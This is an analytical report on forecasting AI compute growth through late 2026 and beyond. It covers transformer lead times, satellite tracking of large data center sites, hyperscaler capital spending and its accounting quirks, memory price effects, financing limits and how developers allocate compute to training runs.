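A developer can order transformers before it has a finished design, a customer or even a site. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes energy developers and utilities reserving factory slots further and further ahead. These reservations shorten the wait for those who make them but lengthen it for other buyers. Stockpiling can later shorten the wait by reducing demand for new units, as happened after utilities bought large numbers of pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023.

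On-site gas turbines let a data center start before its full grid connection is ready. Epoch AI identified both turbines and grid substations in satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Two buildings were probably fully operating by late September 2025, with about 130,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The site reached 250,000 H100e in December, 510,000 in May 2026 and 1,019,000 by the end of November. This eightfold growth took 14 months, about half the average wait for a new power transformer, so the developers must have ordered much of the electrical equipment before the first buildings opened or obtained it outside the normal queue.

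Gas turbines also have a queue, and solar and wind developers don't buy them, so a longer wait for turbines might be better evidence of demand from data centers than a longer wait for transformers. But utilities buy turbines too, so the wait would still partly reflect other demand. If data center developers are buying turbines to avoid slow grid connections, the wait could lengthen just as AI capacity is growing faster than the grid alone would allow. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest campuses proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to generate all their power off the grid.

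Reusing electrical equipment can save data center developers time. A former power plant, factory or cryptocurrency mine may already have a substation and a grid connection, although its transformers have to suit the new load.

Developers can also shorten construction itself. In spring 2025, Meta began installing AI chips in large climate-controlled tents before the permanent buildings were finished. At one site it cleared the land in late April and put up the first structures by late June, and SynMax ranks the project as the fastest of the 138 it studied that year. But Meta's 11 projects overall took longer than the industry average, so forecasters can't assume every site will be this quick.

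Developers can also split a training run across several sites, so that no single site needs all the power. Epoch AI describes multi-campus networks as uncommon in June 2026 but proven at a smaller scale than the largest runs. A power limit at one site therefore doesn't strictly limit the size of a training run, though splitting the run may make it less efficient.

### A delayed site

Data center projects can be delayed for reasons that don't show up in equipment data. For example, construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin paused in January 2025.

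The first phase opened close to the date that Epoch AI had forecast in November 2025, with about 450,000 H100e in operation by mid-April 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a completion date for the rest in the second quarter of 2028, at least seven months after the September 2027 date in the earlier forecast. The pause can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI could already have taken it into account in November 2025. Permits and construction plans can also change, and the owner rarely explains why. Satellite images at least showed that work had stopped, whereas the average wait for a transformer would have been the same whether or not the site was on schedule.

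### Lead times as a floor

A transformer's lead time can set an earliest date for a site that still has to order its equipment:

earliest date for full grid power = order date + wait for the transformer + time to install and test it

A developer that ordered transformers in July 2025 and waited 128 weeks would receive them in December 2027. Installation would take a few months, so the site would open in 2028. If the wait were 210 weeks, the transformers would arrive in July 2029.

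This calculation is most useful for sites two to four years away. Satellites can't track a site before anyone clears the land, and Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has begun, which limits most of its coverage to the next two or three years. Transformer lead times apply even to projects that nobody can see yet. If a sudden rise in AI revenue led developers to plan an extra 20 GW tomorrow, newly ordered transformers could add little grid-powered capacity within the first year.

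The average transformer lead time is only a weak lower bound on how soon a particular data center can open. Outsiders seldom know whether a developer has already reserved its equipment, and the average is a poor guide to the wait for a buyer willing to pay for a better place in the queue. On-site power can also let a project open sooner. The lead time doesn't show how much capacity developers will build once the equipment arrives, so it can't replace a forecast of demand.

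### Tracking construction directly

The alternative is to watch the construction sites, as Epoch AI does by combining satellite images with permits and company statements. It looks for cleared land, then roofs, then cooling equipment and substations. By default, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, but it postpones the date if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

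Cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use, since nearly all of that power turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated from their size that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI then infers the likely type of chip from the owner's recent purchases and works out how many of those chips the site could power.

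The method can produce large errors when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated that one building used an impossible 1.5 GW. Epoch now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

In November 2025, Epoch AI listed five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of total power in 2026, and in June 2026 it forecast their computing capacity. As a first check, the table compares both forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates for the end of November 2026. Total power here is the power of the computing equipment multiplied by 1.3, Epoch AI's typical allowance for cooling and other overheads.

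| Site | 1 GW expected in | Total power, end of November 2026 | H100e expected by then | H100e, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1.6 GW | 1.1 million | 1.48 million |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 1.1 GW | 1.0 million | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1.3 GW | 0.82 million | 0.82 million |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.9 GW | 1.0 million | 0.77 million |
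| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 0.8 GW | 0.74 million | 0.77 million |

The dates for reaching 1 GW were too optimistic. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta still seem to be below 1 GW, although Epoch AI had called Atlanta a borderline case. Colossus 2 had only 560,000 H100e in April, which implies about 0.6 GW if its power grew in proportion to its computing capacity. It must therefore have missed its February date too.

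The June forecasts of capacity were much more accurate, adding up to 4.66 million H100e, 4% below Epoch AI's current estimate of 4.85 million. A shortfall at Prometheus partly offset the extra growth at Colossus 2. This comparison excludes a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, owned by the data center company QTS. Epoch AI expected it to reach 990,000 H100e in mid-November, but it was not among the five largest sites at the end of the month, so it must have had less than 770,000.

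Construction tracking correctly identified which site would have the most computing capacity in 2026, but it forecast that site's capacity no better than simple extrapolation would have. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would lead in 2026 with 1.4 million H100 equivalents. The capacity of the largest site had grown from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 370,000 in October 2025, and extending that growth to the end of November 2026 also gives 1.4 million.

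### Delays and missing projects

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* tests construction tracking on a much larger sample. In September 2025, an industry database listed 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that were due to open by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW opened on time, but projects not on the list added another 5.3 GW, so the total was close to the original 11 GW.

SynMax could identify some delays in advance. For 12 projects, the official opening date was earlier than SynMax's satellite-based estimate of the earliest possible date, and 11 of them opened late. SynMax sells these forecasts and chose its own test, so the result needs independent confirmation. The missing projects are a more serious problem than delays for any list of sites, because a forecaster who corrected only for delays would have predicted about half of the capacity that opened.

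In April 2026, SynMax expected about 10 GW of data center capacity to open that year, although developers had promised over 30 GW. A Financial Times report based on SynMax data, described in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, said many projects would be more than three months late because of shortages of labor, materials and power. The companies denied the delays. Satellite images are useful in such disputes because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues, permits and company publications aren't reliable enough on their own.

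### The outlook to 2028

Epoch AI's June 2026 forecasts include these sites:

| Site | Expected capacity (H100e) | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
| Abilene expansion (Microsoft) | 1.5 million | November 2027 |
| Cedar Rapids (QTS) | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | January 2028 |
| Stargate UAE (OpenAI) | 2.0 million | January 2028 |
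| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1.7 million | March 2028 |
| Fort Wayne (Google) | 1.4 million | April 2028 |

By November, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to become the largest site by power, at about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. For most of these sites, Epoch AI allows an error of six months in the date and a factor of 1.5 in the capacity, and it considers delays more likely than early openings.

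This outlook differs from the trend, and forecasters will soon be able to test it. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If Colossus 2 reaches its planned power with the same mix of chips, it will have about 1.8 million H100e. The seven-month doubling implies almost 4 million by the end of September 2027.

Epoch AI expects the record to return to trend when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion open. Even then, Hyperion's 3.7 million H100e would be well below the roughly 5 million that the trend implies for January 2028, and near the bottom of the prediction interval. A delay of a few months at both sites would put the record clearly below trend. Transformer prices and average waiting times don't provide a comparable warning about 2027, because they don't show which large sites are under construction.

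A pause at the largest site would not necessarily slow the growth of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller data centers that are harder to find, and these could keep adding chips during the pause.

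## Capital spending disclosed by the large cloud companies

A company's accounts cover everything it buys, including purchases for the many smaller data centers that satellite surveys miss. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft publish their capital spending (capex) every quarter and usually forecast it for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capex at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. These figures measure dollars rather than chips, however, and each company defines capex differently.

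### What the companies disclose

The companies report their capital spending (capex) about four weeks after each quarter ends, and most also update their guidance, which is a forecast of capex for the current year. The first guidance for a year usually comes in late January or early February. Before that, executives give only hints, as when Alphabet said in October 2026 that its capex would "increase significantly" in 2027. Some companies also disclose purchase commitments and leases that haven't started yet.

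Many of the differences in how companies define capex come from leases. A finance lease is close to buying an asset on credit, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. If Microsoft took out a ten-year finance lease on a data center worth $10 billion, it would add the full $10 billion to its capex when the lease began. For the same lease, Meta would add only its repayments of principal, roughly $1 billion a year. Neither company includes operating leases in its capex.

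| Company | What its capex figure includes | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | cash spending on property and equipment | includes warehouses and satellites as well as data centers |
| Alphabet | purchases of property and equipment | leaves out chips that Alphabet sells to customers |
| Meta | purchases, plus principal payments on finance leases | leaves out most of the cost of some jointly owned sites |
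| Microsoft | purchases, plus the full value of new finance leases | jumps when a large lease begins |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for 72% of the company's capex in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Counting all of Amazon's capex as data center spending would overstate that year's data center spending by almost $40 billion.

The definitions also matter when comparing Amazon's spending with its guidance. Fitzgerald adds finance leases to cash spending, and by that measure Amazon spent about $179 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Amazon's guidance of $220 billion for the year covers only cash spending. Subtracting the $179 billion from the guidance would leave $41 billion for the fourth quarter, about half of what Amazon spent in the third. Amazon's total for the year will probably exceed $220 billion by Fitzgerald's measure.

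In July 2026, Microsoft lowered its capex outlook for the year from $190 billion to $175 billion because of an accounting change, without changing its plans. It now assumes that its data centers will last 25 years instead of 15. A lease that covers most of a building's useful life usually counts as a finance lease. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which don't count as capex.

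Microsoft's fiscal year also runs from July to June, while the other three companies use calendar years. Adding up its quarters (in billions of dollars) gives very different totals for the two kinds of year:

fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026): 34.9 + 37.5 + 31.9 + 41.0 = 145.3

calendar 2026: 31.9 + 41.0 + 45.2 + about 52 (expected) = about 170

An analyst who added Microsoft's fiscal 2026 to the other companies' calendar 2026 would therefore understate its spending by about $25 billion.

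### Guidance compared with spending

The next table shows capital spending by calendar year for all four companies. Some of the 2024 and 2025 figures come directly from Platformonomics, and the rest are calculated from its growth rates. The last column shows the companies' October guidance.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $84 billion | $135 billion | $220 billion |
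| Alphabet | $53 billion | $92 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $251 billion | $416 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies' first guidance was mostly too low. The next table compares it with analysts' earlier forecasts and with what followed. The last column compares the first guidance with the outcome for 2025 and with the October guidance for 2026, using the midpoint of each range. The early 2025 figures come from two newsletters, Platformonomics (2025) for Alphabet and Platformonomics (2025) for Meta.

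| Company and year | Analysts' forecast | First guidance | Later guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | | $75 billion | | +22% |
| Meta, 2025 | | $60–65 billion | $66–72 billion, then $70–72 billion | +16% |
| Amazon, 2026 | well below $200 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | +10% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion, then $195–205 billion | +11% |
| Meta, 2026 | $97 billion | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion, $130–145 billion, then $135–145 billion | +12% |
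| Microsoft, 2026 | $155 billion | $190 billion | $175 billion, then $170 billion | −11% |

Three-quarters of Microsoft's reduction came from the accounting change, and the rest came from late deliveries by companies that supply it with computing capacity. Microsoft also gave its first guidance for calendar 2026 only in April, when it knew more than the others had in January.

Guidance that was off by 10–22% on the level of spending was off by more on its growth. Alphabet's first guidance for 2025 implied that its capex would grow 43%, but it grew 74%. Meta's first guidance implied growth of 59%, but its capex grew 84%.

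Analysts underestimated spending by even more. In October 2025 they forecast $97 billion for Meta in 2026, according to Newsday. (Newsday calls this "expenses", but Meta's total expenses were already higher than that in 2025.) Amazon's first guidance was far above Wall Street's estimates (Angelo, 2026), and Microsoft exceeded the consensus of $154.6 billion in April, according to Briefs.co. The 2026 consensus for the large technology companies together rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures quoted by The Next Web (2026). A forecaster in early 2026 would have done much better using the companies' own guidance than analysts' estimates.

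Microsoft's quarterly capital spending has been both above and below forecasts. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, more than the $30 billion it had predicted, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $31.9 billion, while analysts expected $34.9 billion, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Microsoft attributed the decline from the previous quarter to the normal timing of construction and leases. Its capital spending rose 29% in the next quarter, so one weak quarter is poor evidence of a slowdown.

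The final figures for 2026 could also fall short of the October guidance. Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its range, and the most it has ever spent in a quarter is $34.9 billion. Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion, up from $51.4 billion in the third quarter.

A simple correction would be to raise a company's first guidance by 10–20%. But this rule is based on only two years, both during a boom, and first guidance would probably be too high in a slump. Total capex can also move differently from spending on AI. AWS and Meta both cut their capex in 2023, the year Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing power grew 5.8-fold. AI was then a small enough part of their budgets that cuts elsewhere hid its growth.

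### Microsoft's canceled leases

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft was dropping data center leases. This raised concerns that Microsoft had more capacity than it needed and that demand for AI computing might be weaker than expected.

Platformonomics describes a "Big Pause" that began in late 2024, in which Microsoft slowed construction and abandoned gigawatts of leases. Microsoft also told investors that its capital spending would grow more slowly, but reversed that guidance a quarter later.

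The inference about demand was wrong. Microsoft's capex was about $46 billion in the first half of 2025 and $72 billion in the second. It rose 56% for the year, and the four companies' combined capex rose 66%. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." The company planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% in that fiscal year.

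One possible explanation is that Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their partnership at the time to let OpenAI get more of its computing power elsewhere. If Microsoft gave up capacity because it expected to serve less of OpenAI's demand, another company could build for OpenAI instead. The leases would then have been evidence of Microsoft's share of the market but not of the market's size.

The pause did affect Microsoft. Its capex grew more slowly in 2025 than the other three companies' did, and in April 2026 Hood expected a capacity shortage to last at least until the end of the year. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) suggests that a company that stops ordering takes a long time to get back in the queue. A forecaster could reasonably have lowered an estimate for Microsoft after the TD Cowen report, but lowering one for the whole industry would also have required evidence that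 other companies were not taking up the capacity.

Similarly, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the more than $50 billion it had forecast, because some outside capacity arrived late. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Hood said that those deliveries had moved to the first half of 2027 and that demand still exceeded supply. The lower capex means less computing capacity in 2026, but it doesn't indicate weaker demand.

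### Removing price increases from capex

If a company discloses how much higher component prices have added to its capex, the correction is simple:

growth at constant prices = (new capex − increase caused by prices) ÷ old capex

In April 2026, Microsoft expected capital expenditure of $190 billion that year, including about $25 billion from higher component prices, up from $118 billion in 2025. Growth would be 61% with the price increases and about 40% without them ((190 − 25) ÷ 118 ≈ 1.40).

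Meta (2026) raised its capex range by $10 billion on the same day. It gave component prices as the main reason and "additional data center costs to support future year capacity" as a smaller one, so prices probably accounted for $5–10 billion. At the midpoint of the new range, Meta's capex would grow 87% in 2026, or 73–80% excluding the effect of prices.

Amazon and Alphabet gave no comparable figures. If higher prices accounted for 13% of spending at all four companies, as at Microsoft, their combined spending growth in 2026 would be about 52% excluding those higher prices, down from 75%.

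The correction also depends on which prices the company used as a baseline, which Microsoft didn't specify. If it compared prices with those in its January plan, the plan already included some of the price increase since 2025, and growth at constant prices was less than 40%. The same applies to Meta, whose January range probably allowed for the price increases of late 2025.

An analyst without a company's own figure can use a price index, but has to compare annual averages. TrendForce expected the contract price of server DRAM to rise about 270% during 2026. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reproduces TrendForce's quarterly figures, which imply that the average price for 2026 was about 320% higher than the average for 2025. The second increase is larger because prices were still low for most of 2025. The analyst also needs to know what share of the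 budget goes to memory, which the companies don't disclose.

The effect on a single quarter can be larger. Microsoft's capex rose by $9.1 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. The company had expected about $5 billion of the increase to come from component prices, so higher prices probably accounted for more than half of the growth.

### TrendForce's forecast of memory's share

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts a much larger effect in 2027. It expects the capex of major cloud companies to grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, while memory's share rises from 47% to 68%. Setting capex in 2026 at 100 shows what would be left for everything else:

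| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 47 | 102 | +117% |
| Everything else | 53 | 48 | −9% |
| Total | 100 | 150 | +50% |

"Everything else" has to cover processors, networking, buildings, power equipment and the profits of chip designers such as Nvidia. Spending on buildings is hard to cut because many are already under construction. Buildings and other long-lived assets made up about a quarter of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026, and data centers made up about 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure.

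If buildings took 25–35 of the 100 in 2026, 18–28 went to the non-memory part of servers and networks. If spending on buildings stayed the same in 2027, the amount left for this equipment would fall by 18–28%, to 13–23. Even if each dollar bought 30% more computing power, the companies would add about as much in 2027 as in 2026, compared with recent growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

The forecast for 2027 is hard to reconcile with the companies' other spending. If buildings kept their 35% share of capex, buildings and memory together would take 103% of the total. If the share for buildings fell to 25%, only 7% would be left for processors, networking and chip designers' profits.

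Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of what chip designers spent on AI chip components at the end of 2025. That share can't be compared directly with TrendForce's 47%, because cloud companies pay much more for a finished chip than its components cost. If Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, components make up a quarter of a chip's price and memory about 16% (0.25 × 0.63). The $31.5 billion that the four largest chip designers spent on HBM in 2025 equals only about 8% of the four cloud companies' capex, so most of TrendForce's 47% would have to come from ordinary memory and SSDs.

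Microsoft's $25 billion figure for component prices gives a rough check on the 47%, assuming that the whole amount came from memory and storage and that their prices rose as much as server DRAM prices.

- If Microsoft measured the increase from average 2025 prices, it would be spending about $33 billion on ordinary memory and storage, or 17% of its $190 billion outlook.
- If it measured the increase from prices in the first quarter of 2026, it would be spending about $70 billion, or 37%.

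HBM adds perhaps another 8%, for a total of 25–45%. TrendForce's estimate for 2026 is slightly above this range, so it is high but possible.

World memory sales are another check on the forecast for 2027. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that they will rise from $837 billion in 2026 to $1,076 billion in 2027. Applying TrendForce's growth rate and shares to the four American companies gives memory spending of about $343 billion in 2026 and $745 billion in 2027. Their spending would grow by $400 billion while the whole market grew by only about $240 billion, so other buyers would have to cut their combined spending by a third. TrendForce's group of cloud companies is probably larger, which would make the two forecasts even harder to reconcile. Gartner's forecast could be too low, but world sales would have to reach about $1,240 billion in 2027 just to keep other buyers' spending from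 falling.

Memory prices would also have to keep rising quickly. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow 27% in 2027. If cloud companies' purchases grow at that rate, a 117% increase in spending requires an average price increase of about 71% (2.17 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.71). Based on TrendForce's August figures, if ordinary server DRAM stayed at its late-2026 price, its average price in 2027 would be only about 21% higher than in 2026. Even if HBM prices doubled, the overall average increase would still be less than 71%, because HBM is too small a part of the total.

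TrendForce is probably right that memory's share of capex will rise, since HBM contracts for 2027 are much more expensive, but its forecast of 68% is probably too high. The forecast assumes that capex grows only 50%, although TrendForce notes that cloud companies may increase their budgets to get the AI chips they want. If memory spending did reach 102, on a scale where capex before this growth is 100, total capex would have to grow 71% for spending on everything else to grow 30%.

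### From spending to working chips

Capex includes assets that come into use at different times. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking in the third quarter of 2026. This equipment can add computing power within weeks or months. The 35% that went to data centers mostly prepares space for chips bought later. If spending on buildings grows faster than spending on servers, total capex gives an earlier signal but overstates near-term growth in compute.

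Spending commitments can extend much further into the future. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centers and related items, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta's is over $800 billion.

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that hadn't begun. Together these equal more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate. They are stronger evidence of its plans than a remark about next year's budget, because contracts are costly to break. Dividing the $1.08 trillion total by five would not give annual capex, however, because the total includes energy and operating leases. It can also rise because contracts get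 longer or components get more expensive.

Alphabet now sells systems built around its TPUs to other companies, and it counts the unsold systems as inventory. The systems add to the world's computing power when customers install them, but they never appear in Alphabet's capital spending.

Meta's accounts also omit some data centers, in its case because outside investors own most of the projects. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, so its own capex will include at most about $8 billion of the construction cost, even though it plans to use the whole sites. It will start paying to lease the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029.

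### Financing limits

A company can pay for capex from its operating cash flow, the cash its business generates. The remainder is its free cash flow. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the capex of the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

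Epoch AI fitted the trends to quarterly figures from early 2023 to early 2026. It counted only cash payments, because a new finance lease requires little money at the start. On these trends, the crossing dates ranged from before mid-2026 for Oracle to the third quarter of 2028 for Microsoft, with Alphabet crossing in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027.

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, according to Fitzgerald. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, partly because of a European Commission fine and the cost of TPU systems for sale. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. Over the previous 12 months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

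A company with negative free cash flow can keep building by borrowing, selling shares or spending its savings. Meta (2026) raised $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter, when its free cash flow was $0.8 billion, and ended the quarter with about $90 billion in cash and securities. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*.

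The table gives a rough projection of how long this could continue. It assumes that the four companies' operating cash flow, about $580 billion in 2025, grows 23% a year and that their capex is $730 billion in 2026. In the slower case, capex then grows 37% a year, which would bring it to the $1 trillion Fitzgerald considers likely in 2027. In the faster case, it grows 70% a year.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex, slower case | Shortfall | Capex, faster case | Shortfall |
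|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $714 billion | $730 billion | $16 billion | $730 billion | $16 billion |
| 2027 | $878 billion | $1,000 billion | $122 billion | $1,241 billion | $363 billion |
| 2028 | $1,080 billion | $1,370 billion | $290 billion | $2,110 billion | $1,030 billion |

The companies could probably raise $122 billion in 2027 without much difficulty, and perhaps $363 billion. A trillion-dollar shortfall in 2028 would be about 12 times the size of Alphabet's share sale. Capex growth of 70% therefore looks affordable through 2027 but would be hard to sustain in 2028 unless AI revenue made operating cash flow grow much faster. Cash flow growth may already be speeding up, since operating cash flow rose 29% at Microsoft in the latest quarter and 30% at Amazon in the year to March.

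The shortfalls would be smaller if the companies leased more of their data centers, because outside investors would pay the construction costs. Frontier developers can also raise their own money. In an August 2026 study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

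## How much new compute goes into training runs

Even if funding for new data centers continues, more compute doesn't necessarily mean larger training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. Grok 4, from 2025, is usually estimated to have taken about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone who predicted the world's chip supply perfectly could still have been badly wrong about the size of the Claude training runs.

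### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced the figure on December 4, 2026, and said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed. Some models were well below the limit, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results after pretraining has taught it to predict text. The low figure therefore can't be the result of leaving out a large later stage of training.

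The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement also covers only released models. Charts that Anthropic published the same day include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November model is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2.

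Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not apply to them and don't contradict the estimate for Grok 4. The figures do show how unreliable outside estimates can be when a developer publishes nothing about its hardware. Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly by working backwards from the price of using them and a plausible profit margin.

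After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, and that the models were smaller. This cut the estimated number of operations by a factor of four but the number of chips only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because an H100 does 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed. An estimate of FLOP can therefore be off by a larger factor than the corresponding estimate of chips.

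A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small compared with what Anthropic could have done. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the use of about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization and with 8-bit arithmetic, the whole fleet would have needed

10²⁶ ÷ (1.19 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 105,000 seconds, or about 29 hours

No developer would stop serving customers and doing research, even for a day, to train one model. But a shortage of chips clearly didn't determine the size of most Claude models. Anthropic more likely kept them small because larger models cost more to run with every use.

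### From the world's chips to one run

Several decisions separate the world's compute stock from the largest training run:

chips in the run = operating stock × developer's share × share used for research and development (R&D) × part of the R&D chips assigned to the run

The run's training compute then depends on the speed of the chips, their utilization and the length of the run.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 20–30% of the world's operating compute, depending on how long new chips took to install. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta, probably used another 15%. Their parent companies owned about a third of the world's compute, but used much of it to recommend videos, choose advertisements and serve Google's cloud customers.

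A developer's share of compute can change even when no new chips are made. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. The deal moved compute from one frontier developer to another without changing the world's total.

Frontier developers' shares of the world's compute have mostly been rising. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an Epoch AI scenario, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry, so component supply should be a much better guide to frontier developers' compute than it is today.

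### Serving users, experiments and final training

A developer divides its compute between serving users and R&D. Most of the R&D compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

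To get the smaller figure, Epoch AI estimated the cost of each final run for models that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It left out the trial runs that prepare for a large run. A big model that OpenAI trained but never released would also have counted as research, so the 10% share is probably too low for large runs in general.

OpenAI's total cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to reports that Epoch AI collected. R&D made up about three-quarters of the total in 2024 ($5 billion) but only about half in 2025. If final training runs still made up 10% of R&D spending in 2025, OpenAI spent about $0.8 billion on them (16.3 × 0.5 × 0.1). That would be about 60% more than in 2024, while total cloud spending grew by 140%.

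A training run can use a small share of the year's compute but a large share of the chips while it is running. For example, a run that occupies 40% of a developer's R&D chips for 90 days uses about 10% of the year's R&D compute (0.4 × 90 ÷ 365).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives some allocation figures. In the week of July 13–20, 2026, safety research took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within the R&D that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities.

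A compute forecaster needs to separate final training runs from small experiments, but these percentages group them together because they divide R&D by purpose. One week would also be a poor sample, because a large run can start or finish between two measurements.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a much fuller disclosure, which developers might publish every two weeks. It would show how much compute goes to serving customers, safeguards, research that improves capabilities, and other research, and how much sits idle. Forecasters would learn a lot from the figures for serving customers and idle chips. But the proposal combines experiments, data generation and training under capabilities research, so forecasters still couldn't see the size of the largest training run.

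### A year in which only the largest run stands still

Suppose the world has 12 million H100e in operation and a developer uses 10% of them. The developer assigns 60% of its chips to R&D, and its largest run takes 15% of the R&D chips. A year later, the world has three times as much compute and the developer still has 10% of it. Its product has become popular, so it now uses only 40% of its chips for R&D. It would also rather test many ideas than train one huge model, so its largest run takes 7.5% of the R&D chips.

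| H100e | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's operating stock | 12,000,000 | 36,000,000 | 3× |
| Developer's compute | 1,200,000 | 3,600,000 | 3× |
| Serving users | 480,000 | 2,160,000 | 4.5× |
| Experiments and other research | 612,000 | 1,332,000 | 2.2× |
| Largest run | 108,000 | 108,000 | 1× |

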